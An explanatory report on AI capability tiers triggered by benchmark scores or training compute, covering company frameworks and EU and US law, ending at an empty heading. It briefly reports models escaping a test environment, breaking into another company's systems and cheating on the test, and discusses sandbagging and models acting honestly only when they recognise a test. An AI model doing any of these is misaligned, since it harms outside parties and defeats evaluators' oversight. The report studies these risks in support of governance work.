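# Capability tiers defined by a single benchmark score, and how well they track real-world AI harm

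## What a capability tier is and how a score could track harm

An AI capability tier is a category that a company or government assigns to an AI model based on what the model can do. The tier determines which duties or safeguards apply, such as tighter security around the model's files, a block on certain requests, or a report to a regulator. Many tiers depend on a single number, which may be the model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models), the length of the tasks it can finish, or the amount of computing used to train it. A model enters the tier when this number reaches a set value, called the cutoff. For example, a model that answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly would enter a tier with a cutoff of 50% but not one with a cutoff of 70%.

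Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, published the first schemes of this sort for their own models in late 2023. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. More than a dozen developers had published a scheme by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

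Capability tier schemes exist to prevent harm, but a benchmark score only describes a model's answers on a test. Realised harm, meaning recorded damage such as deaths, stolen money or systems broken into, comes several steps later, and most of those steps involve people, materials and defences that no test of the model covers.

### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is a cutoff on the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵. A capability threshold is a cutoff on what the model can do. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. For example, it might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic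 damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points.

Older industries use risk thresholds routinely. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI developers have little data from past incidents, so they estimate such probabilities mostly from modelling and expert judgement. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to estimate low.

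Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute, which a developer can count and forecast early, to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and using capability to decide when safeguards are required. Risk thresholds would mostly help people decide how high to set the capability cutoff.

This arrangement uses capability as a proxy for risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors, such as the threat landscape, that affect its likelihood. Koessler and colleagues also note this gap and expect it to make cutoffs too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model and society may have improved its defences. But the same omission makes a cutoff too lax if attackers are more numerous or targets weaker than the people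 who chose it assumed.

### If the model can do X, apply safeguard Y

Company frameworks say that if a model can do X, the company will apply safeguard Y before releasing the model or training it further. The Frontier Model Forum describes two decisions. The company first checks whether the model has an "enabling capability", one that could make extreme harm possible if the model were released without extra safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario where someone develops a biological weapon. If the model has such a capability, the company then judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If they do, the model may still be fit for release.

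The conditional form is attractive because it lets developers delay safeguards against abilities that no model yet has, while stating in advance what they will do when one appears. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company has strong incentives to find the risk of a finished model acceptable, and that a risk threshold fixed beforehand makes that harder. The same reasoning applies to capability thresholds.

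A test score normally governs only the first decision. The second needs a baseline for measuring the remaining risk, and developers use different ones. Some compare the risk with the model to the risk at a fixed date. Others measure marginal risk, the amount a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including rival models. Suppose ten companies each release a model that raises the yearly chance of some attack by 0.1 percentage points, and each has a limit of 0.2. No company crosses its limit, yet the chance has risen by about one percentage point. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline would reveal this increase, but it would also hold back a careful company while its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

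### The chain from score to damage

A score can track harm only through a chain of steps, each of which can weaken or break the connection.

1. From the score to ability outside the test. Real tasks are longer and messier than test items, and they come without an answer key.
2. From ability to uplift. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had. A model that explains only what a search engine would turn up gives none.
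3. From uplift to attempts. Somebody must want to cause the harm, have access to the model and decide to try.
4. From attempts to success. Here the attacker meets bottlenecks, steps that stop most attempts, such as laboratory skill or access to a target.
5. From success to damage. The loss depends on what the attacker hit and how quickly the defenders responded, and it enters the record only if someone notices and reports it.

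A threat model describes a path from an actor and a capability to a specific harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on how developers test for dangerous abilities, suggests combining measured uplift with the number of potential actors, how likely they are to pursue harm, and how likely they are to succeed in real conditions. It also says that researchers have no agreed method for combining these factors.

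The harm from an attack can depend heavily on a late step. Suppose a gang steals from bank accounts, using an AI model to write deceptive messages to 100 account holders a month. The model scores 30% on a test of persuasive writing, and the score exactly predicts the share of people deceived, so 30 people give up their passwords. To get the money out, the gang needs accomplices who will accept transfers, and it has only enough of them to empty ten accounts a month at $5,000 each, for $50,000 in damage. If a new model doubles the score to 60%, 60 people give up their passwords, but the gang can still empty only ten accounts, so the damage stays at $50,000 a month.

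With s for the score as a fraction and K for the number of accounts the accomplices can handle, the monthly damage is

$5,000 × min(100s, K).

When K is 10, the damage stops rising once the score reaches 10%. When K is 100, raising the score from 30% to 60% doubles the damage from $150,000 to $300,000. A cutoff at 50% would therefore prevent much of the second gang's damage but none of the first's, even though both use the same model with the same score. The damage levels off because a gang's capacity is fixed. If the later obstacle were instead random, such as a bank that blocks two transfers in three, doubling the number of stolen passwords would still double the loss, but from a lower base.

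The actor's starting point matters in the same way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The rungs of the ladder are expertise, money, materials, access and staff, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. AI can add only some of the rungs. A model may explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it can't supply centrifuges. The same model may therefore be no use to a novice but give a well-equipped laboratory the knowledge it still lacks.

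Two results from biology, both reported by CSIS, suggest that a model that helps people with one step toward harm may not help them with the next. In one study, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10 in 100 would have succeeded with only the internet, about 34 in 100 would succeed with the model.) In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models of mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a sequence of practical stages. However, a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and developers have since released much stronger models.

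The chain need not include a human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested on cybersecurity skills had escaped their isolated environment, broken into another company's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A score earned that way would reflect considerable ability, but not the ability the test was designed to measure.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

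Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A reasoning benchmark lacks it if models score well by recalling memorised answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, examined how carefully benchmark makers address construct validity. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them by keyword and an automated screen, and had 29 experts read the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

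Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 27% took at least some of their material from convenient sources, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to overlook. The reviewers give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles large numbers. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

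Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which may be the most serious flaw for a tier. On a benchmark of 100 independent questions, a model with a true success rate of 50% will score 55 or more nearly one time in five by chance, so a cutoff at 55 would put it in the upper tier only on some runs.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also covers published academic benchmarks, so it is not enough to judge the quality of the private tests that companies build for their own tiers.

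Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. Valid tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order, and they should agree less with tests of other properties. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly, which may mean that some are bad tests or that their makers understood the label in different but defensible ways. Capability benchmarks did correlate, but reasoning tests agreed with tests of other capabilities, such as knowledge, about as closely as they agreed with each other. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did.

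If the pattern for capability also holds for tests of dangerous skills, a cutoff on one named skill would work much like a cutoff on general ability, and would include models that are not especially capable of causing the harm in question. This is a guess, because every benchmark in the study consists of single exchanges, whereas many dangerous tasks take long sequences of actions.

### Saturation, elicitation and rule-out tests

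Even a valid benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them. If every new model scores between 97% and 99%, a cutoff at 80% puts them all in the upper tier and a cutoff at 98% sorts them largely by luck. Developers then write a harder test, and somebody has to choose a new cutoff, because the same score on the new test doesn't represent the same level of capability.

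The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model refused to answer, the prompts were poor, or the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping versions of a model with fewer refusals for testing, since even attackers with modest resources can often get round a model's restrictions. The effort testers put into elicitation should depend on the resources a realistic adversary could use. Elicitation methods improve after a model's release, so the Forum also suggests treating a result as valid for a limited time.

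Elicitation matters most for rule-out tests, where people take a model's failure to show that it lacks a dangerous capability. Experts first identify a skill an attacker needs to succeed, such as troubleshooting work in a virology laboratory. If a novice with the model still performs well below an expert, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck remains and treat that route to harm as closed. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only as novices approach expert level, and that the experts chose the right bottleneck. The Forum acknowledges that they may have chosen the wrong one, since a model that fails a test of devising new biological threats might still help an attacker at some stage that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, each of which fails the test alone.

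Passing a rule-out test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that passes has one skill that an attack requires, but the attacker may still lack materials, money or a target. As models reach top scores on these tests, developers can no longer use the results to argue that a model is safe, but the scores are also little evidence that it is dangerous.

### Where the cutoff should sit

A cost-benefit calculation gives an answer in principle. Let p be the probability that releasing a model leads to a certain harm over some period, L the loss if it does, C the cost of the safeguards over the same period, and e the share of the harm that the safeguards would prevent. Without safeguards the expected loss is pL. With them it is C + (1 − e)pL, the cost of the safeguards plus the harm that gets through. Safeguards are worth having when the second sum is smaller than the first:

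C + (1 − e)pL < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(eL).

Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million, the harm would cost $10 billion and the safeguards would prevent half of it. Then C/(eL) is $20 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.4%, and the company should act once the probability of harm, p, exceeds that. Setting a benchmark cutoff also requires an estimate of how p rises with the score. If p is 0.1% for a model that scores 40, 0.4% at 60 and 1% at 80, the cutoff belongs at 60. The estimates of p depend on the whole chain described above, which makes them the weakest part of the calculation.

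People who accept the same estimates can still want different cutoffs, because C, L and e depend on value judgements and guesses about how others will behave.

| Position | C | L | e | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Counts the benefits that legitimate users would lose | $100 million | $10 billion | 0.5 | 2% |
| Puts a higher value on the lives at stake | $20 million | $40 billion | 0.5 | 0.1% |
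| Expects attackers to switch to an unprotected rival model | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.1 | 2% |

Even if all four agree that p is 0.5%, the first and third want safeguards now and the other two do not. More testing of the model would not settle this disagreement. People also differ in their attitudes to risk. The formula treats a 0.4% chance of losing $10 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $40 million, but someone who especially fears rare catastrophes will want safeguards sooner.

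Koessler and colleagues say that anyone setting a risk threshold faces the same difficulties: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in each. These difficulties persist even where people have long experience of setting thresholds. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits frontier AI at all, because it copes badly with deep uncertainty and with harms that nobody can price. That is a reason not to treat 0.4% as a precise answer, but it is a weaker objection to using the formula to find out which of its terms two people disagree about.

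### What experts agree on

In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, many of them from the OECD's own network of AI advisers. The results appear in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a white paper from researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

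Respondents agreed most strongly on procedure. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (a mean of 1.56) and governments can enforce (1.46). They thought conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and they firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set them (−1.43). They also favoured several types of threshold with different purposes (1.13). They thought capability thresholds should show when a model needs further safeguards (1.21), but agreed just as strongly that the limitations of existing model tests make such thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21).

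Respondents agreed that compute alone should never determine whether a risk is unacceptable (mean 1.20). Their answers varied most on whether any threshold should use compute (mean 0.28), followed by whether capability thresholds should be used to decide on pausing development. They rejected a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks (mean −0.67) but did not settle on how many tiers there should be instead. Their average answer was exactly 0.00 on whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release.

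The researchers did not ask respondents whether thresholds are a good idea, and they warn that the questionnaire may have implied that they are. The answers also predate the strongest current models by about two years.

Some of the sharpest differences were between private-sector respondents and everyone else, although the private-sector group made up only about a fifth of the sample, a few dozen people at most. Private-sector respondents leaned against using compute to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others leaned in favour (0.79). The formula above also requires capability cutoffs to follow from a prior judgement of how much risk is acceptable. Respondents outside the private sector supported this idea (0.70), while those in it were close to neutral (−0.08).

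## Company rules triggered by one benchmark score

Most AI companies describe their cutoffs in words, such as "meaningful uplift", and decide for themselves whether a model has reached one. A few have tied a decision to a score on a named test. The clearest examples are Magic, a small American company that builds coding models, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Magic uses its score to decide when to start checking its models for dangerous capabilities, while xAI uses its score to decide whether it may release a model.

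### Magic's coding score

Magic's 2024 AGI Readiness Policy requires the company to introduce full testing for dangerous capabilities once its models reach a certain score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. It has 1,055 problems, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page. The model writes a program for each problem, and the program passes if it produces the expected output on a set of test cases. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can break into a network or design a pathogen.

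Magic chose a score just above what the best public models achieved in mid-2024. The score marked the point at which Magic would catch up with its competitors, and nobody claimed that models became dangerous at that score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses similar reasoning in its template for companies, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*. A company that adopts it runs only low-cost tests while its models score below a "General Capability Threshold", because a score below the threshold indicates that they are behind the frontier. If stronger models are already available, a weaker one should add little to what an attacker can do.

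A fixed cutoff soon stops separating frontier models from others. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) ranking, the top three models scored 90.52%, 89.78% and 89.48% as of September 2026. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 87.7% on version 6 of the benchmark for MAI-Thinking-1, which it ranks only among the strongest models of similar size. Test set-ups differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but any cutoff up to the mid-80s would include all four models.

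Vals AI says the benchmark has saturated and no longer runs it on new models, while Stanford AIMS Lab lists it as unsaturated. Each has a point, since the best models still fail about one problem in ten but the top three are only about one percentage point apart. With 1,055 independent problems, the standard error of a score near 90% is about 0.9 points, so the test can hardly rank those three.

With an outdated trigger, Magic would err on the side of caution. It would have to fully test a model far behind the leaders, and some of that work would be unnecessary. Raising the cutoff as the leaders improve would preserve its original meaning but allow risk creep, since a company could stay just behind the leaders and never test thoroughly.

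The timing of the test also matters. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes new base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to answer questions and complete tasks well. Magic compares base models by how well they predict unseen text, because their answers vary so much with the wording of a prompt that tests of those answers are unreliable. A LiveCodeBench score taken at this stage would therefore reveal little.

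A small amount of further training can quickly change a model's score. Magic reports that its largest new model passed 90% on AIME, a mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that used about 0.2% as much computing as the original training. A developer that tested only before this step could miss most of the model's usable ability. Magic plans to update its AGI Readiness Policy to cover safety requirements during reinforcement learning as well as conditions for deployment.

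### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, makes deployment conditional on a "dishonesty rate" below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Suppose a model correctly states that a firm has recalled a product, but denies the recall when told to act as the firm's press officer. That counts as a lie because the model contradicts its own earlier answer. A model that sincerely gets the fact wrong both times is inaccurate but not dishonest.

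*The MASK Benchmark* describes 1,000 scenarios released for public use, and its companion post, *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, reports tests of 30 models. The news site gentic.news gives lie rates from the study of 63% for xAI's own Grok 2, 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 48.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 44.5% for GPT-4o. The site gets the benchmark's full name wrong, so its figures may also be wrong. If they are right, o3-mini and GPT-4o already met xAI's condition, but Grok 2 did not.

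xAI attaches no explanation to the choice of one half. The limit also falls close enough to some of the scores for chance to matter. With a true lie rate of 48.6%, o3-mini would fail on about 19% of fresh sets of 1,000 independent scenarios.

MASK measures how often a model lies, which is a behaviour rather than a capability, since almost any current model is able to lie. A developer that finds a high lie rate can try to reduce it, whereas one that finds a dangerous capability will often leave it in place and add safeguards, because honest customers may need the same skill.

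*The MASK Benchmark* found that instructing models to always be honest improved their honesty by about 12%. If those are percentage points, this one instruction would lower DeepSeek-V3's lie rate from 53.5% to about 41.5%, taking it from failing xAI's rule to passing it. xAI includes an instruction not to deceive users in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. But a business customer that writes its own system prompt may leave that instruction out, and the lie rate from the test would then no longer describe the product in use.

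A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as xAI acknowledges. A dishonest model could tell the truth during the test, whereas recognising a test wouldn't help a weak model solve a hard programming problem. Still, a limit on lying should last longer than a limit on coding skill in one respect. The MASK paper states with confidence that honesty does not improve as models get larger, so general progress alone is unlikely to make the cutoff meaningless.

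The link between the lie rate and catastrophe is much less clear. xAI uses MASK to manage the risk of losing control of an AI system, but it calls such scenarios speculative and says only that a tendency to deceive might make them worse. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment (disaster caused by a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Its author added a week later that xAI had not replied.

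The criticism is largely right. A model that lies in half of its press-officer scenarios may have no aims of its own, and one that lies rarely but selectively would pass easily. Lying rates still have some connection to risk, because developers rely partly on models' own reports to supervise them. That is a reason to measure honesty, but it doesn't justify using a rate of one half as the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

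xAI has a second numerical condition, for biology and chemistry. On an internal set of questions that Grok should refuse, it must answer fewer than one in 20. This measures how well a safeguard works. An average of that kind can hide a good deal from someone who keeps trying. If each reworded request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and Grok may refuse some questions every time, but the condition does not distinguish a model that never answers the worst questions from one that sometimes does.

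In December 2025 xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced the August document and kept both benchmark cutoffs. xAI had promised in August to add thresholds on other benchmarks, and it repeated the promise in December without adding any. It also changed its definition of a catastrophe. The August document focused on events with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The December one uses a definition from California law, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. xAI tightened its definition of harm without changing the cutoffs, which suggests that it did not derive the cutoffs from the definition.

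### Three zones instead of one cutoff

Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses a yellow line and a red line for each type of risk. The yellow line gives early warning, and the red line marks a risk that the laboratory considers intolerable. A model below both lines is in the green zone and suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. The yellow zone calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and the red zone calls for suspending development or deployment.

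The laboratory tested recent models from several developers and placed none in the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and strategic deception, although some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most were yellow, and said a firmer answer would need detailed threat modelling.

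A middle zone lets evaluators express doubt about a model without clearing it or calling for a halt. Using it also has few consequences for them. If developers had treated the yellow zone for persuasion as binding, most of the models in the study would have needed a controlled release, but the laboratory has no authority over other companies' products.

### How twelve company frameworks compare

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed how far companies' safety frameworks commit them to anything definite. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

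The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54%. The team warns that scoring involves judgement and discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

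Numerical cutoffs were rare. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on the criterion for quantitative risk indicators, which are measurable levels of capability, or of some other sign of danger, that trigger a response. OpenAI stood out for its threshold on AI that speeds up its own development, but that threshold is a rate of progress, not a benchmark score.

No company scored above 10% for quantitative limits on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail. Stelling and colleagues write that none specifies a measurable limit, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's restrictions. xAI's limit of one answer in 20 seems to be a weak counterexample, because xAI built the test for internal use, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

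xAI and Magic had simple numerical rules but did not score high overall, receiving 16% and 11%. xAI scored 21% on analysing risk, above the median of 17%, but its 5% on treating risk was the lowest of any company. The assessment requires a complete argument that states how much harm the company will tolerate, which measurement shows that a model is approaching that level, which safeguards then apply, and why those safeguards are enough. A benchmark cutoff provides only the measurement. None of the 12 companies expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, so none could show that a particular benchmark score corresponded to the level of harm it would tolerate.

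The results describe what companies have published rather than how they behave, so a company with careful but unpublished procedures would score badly, and one that published a cutoff too high to catch anything could score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although the company had committed to sharing them.

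### Anthropic's move from numbers to judgement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter security and deployment rules at each level. One sign that a model had reached the third level was a 50% success rate on a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this cutoff with descriptions of dangerous abilities, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and presented the change as a more flexible approach. Test scores still counted as evidence, but people had to judge whether a model fit the description.

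Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2, from May 2025. That version left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who reported it to the board and to an outside oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk, and it promised to press the US government for regulation in that case.

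In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally when safeguards fall short. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. After the change, the company relied on judgement to decide both whether a model had crossed a threshold and what to do about it.

Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for publishing extensive reasons for the revision. They are more critical of rules that depend on what competitors do, which they also find at Google DeepMind and Meta. Under such rules, if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. The worry that a less careful company will take the lead is somewhat reasonable, but every company can make the same argument about the others.

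### Fixed scores against judgement

The main advantage of a published score is that outsiders can check it. The MASK scenarios are public, so anyone with access to Grok can run them and compare the result with xAI's limit, though the result could be disputed if prompts and settings differ. Outsiders can't check a phrase such as "severe risk" this way. A number fixed in advance is also harder to reinterpret once a model is ready for release.

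The company can still change the rule. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final framework in August no longer contained them. xAI instead cited outside assessments that its models remained below the level of a human professional, and relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them, but observers could notice the problem only because the draft had contained numbers.

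Google DeepMind also made its wording vaguer. An earlier version of its framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI research. The next version referred only to "historical rates".

California law may give companies a further reason to avoid numerical limits. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, but exceeding a numerical limit would be easier to prove than poor judgement. A company could therefore reduce its legal exposure by writing a less precise framework.

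Judgement has advantages where tests are poor. A reviewer can notice that a benchmark has saturated, that a model seems to recognise the test, or that a new tool has made an old score irrelevant. Stelling and colleagues cite the view that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a rule depends on the MASK score, for instance, staff may spend their time lowering the lie rate when some other behaviour worries them more. But the reviewers usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Internal audit, a standard check in banking and aviation, was entirely missing from seven of the 12 frameworks.

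The choice between the two should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Magic's rule uses a crude score to order more testing, so a false alarm wastes some effort. A model below the trigger could be dangerous in ways that have little to do with programming contests, but the company remains free to test it. xAI's rule uses a crude score as a condition for release, and a model that passes wrongly may reach millions of people. In that case, a company could treat the score as a minimum requirement and use judgement only to make it stricter. xAI's executives could then hold back a model that lied in 45% of the MASK scenarios but could not approve one that lied in 55%.

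## Training-compute cutoffs in European and American law

Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly based their cutoffs on training compute rather than test scores. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but has no working model to test. The cutoff is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in American laws and proposals.

### How developers count compute

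*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two estimation methods. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed the chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60%. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of peak, these chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days.

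The other method starts from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data, the total is therefore about

C = 6ND.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A simple estimate from those two numbers gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by a factor of two. The largest training runs grow by that much in about six months, so the difference matters mainly for models close to a cutoff.

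Agreeing on which operations to count is harder. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by other models). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the long initial run. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and that other companies may repeat it many times. That advice quickly became outdated, since the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training. Erben and colleagues would count everything that directly changes the model's parameters but exclude general-purpose synthetic data, because a developer can store it and use it for other models. They acknowledge that this exclusion is hard to reconcile with the preamble.

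Despite these problems, compute has practical advantages for a regulator. Heim and Koessler point out that it is easy to calculate, that cloud companies could help check it without learning a developer's secrets, and that it rises with cost, which keeps the burden on well-funded companies. They also consider it hard to evade, because using less compute generally makes a model worse. That holds for large cuts, but a developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and lose very little.

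### The European presumption

The EU has two training-compute cutoffs. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or images and was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore that it poses a systemic risk.

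The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the cutoff or learning that the model will reach it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A company that modifies somebody else's model can have duties of its own. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

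A company can rebut the presumption by arguing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Capabilities can't be tested before training, so Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the planned model with existing ones. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

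The cutoff was meant to capture the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at that scale costs tens of millions of euros, while Erben and colleagues cite about $7 million for the same amount of compute. Neither figure indicates when a model becomes dangerous. Like Magic's coding score, the cutoff marked the level that leading models had reached at the time.

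### American definitions and revenue tests

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to tell the government about these models, describe how they protected the models' files, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order set a lower cutoff of 10²³ for models that use biological sequence data (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

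California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act kept the 10²⁶ figure in their definitions of a frontier model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from June, does the same. The draft counts compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer.

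| Rule | Compute cutoff | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | None | Notify the government, report on security and red-teaming |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for "large" developers | Publish reports on new models and report safety incidents; large developers also publish a risk framework |
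| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10²⁶ | Over $50 million a year for any developer, over $500 million for "large" ones | Much the same as the state laws, plus outside audits of large developers |

The revenue tests spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. At the price Erben and colleagues cite, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million. A start-up with billions from investors and $40 million in sales could train a model with that much compute and have no duties under the federal draft. The state laws would still apply to it, because they use revenue only to identify large developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

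That difference could matter a lot, because the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Forum expects this to affect laws such as SB 53 and RAISE the most. From 2028, the head of a federal AI standards centre would recommend each year whether to update the draft's key definitions.

Under the draft, compute determines which models auditors examine. The auditors would then judge whether a developer has done enough by asking whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This resembles the cost-benefit calculation for setting a cutoff and depends on the same uncertain estimates of harm.

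### How a fixed number drifts

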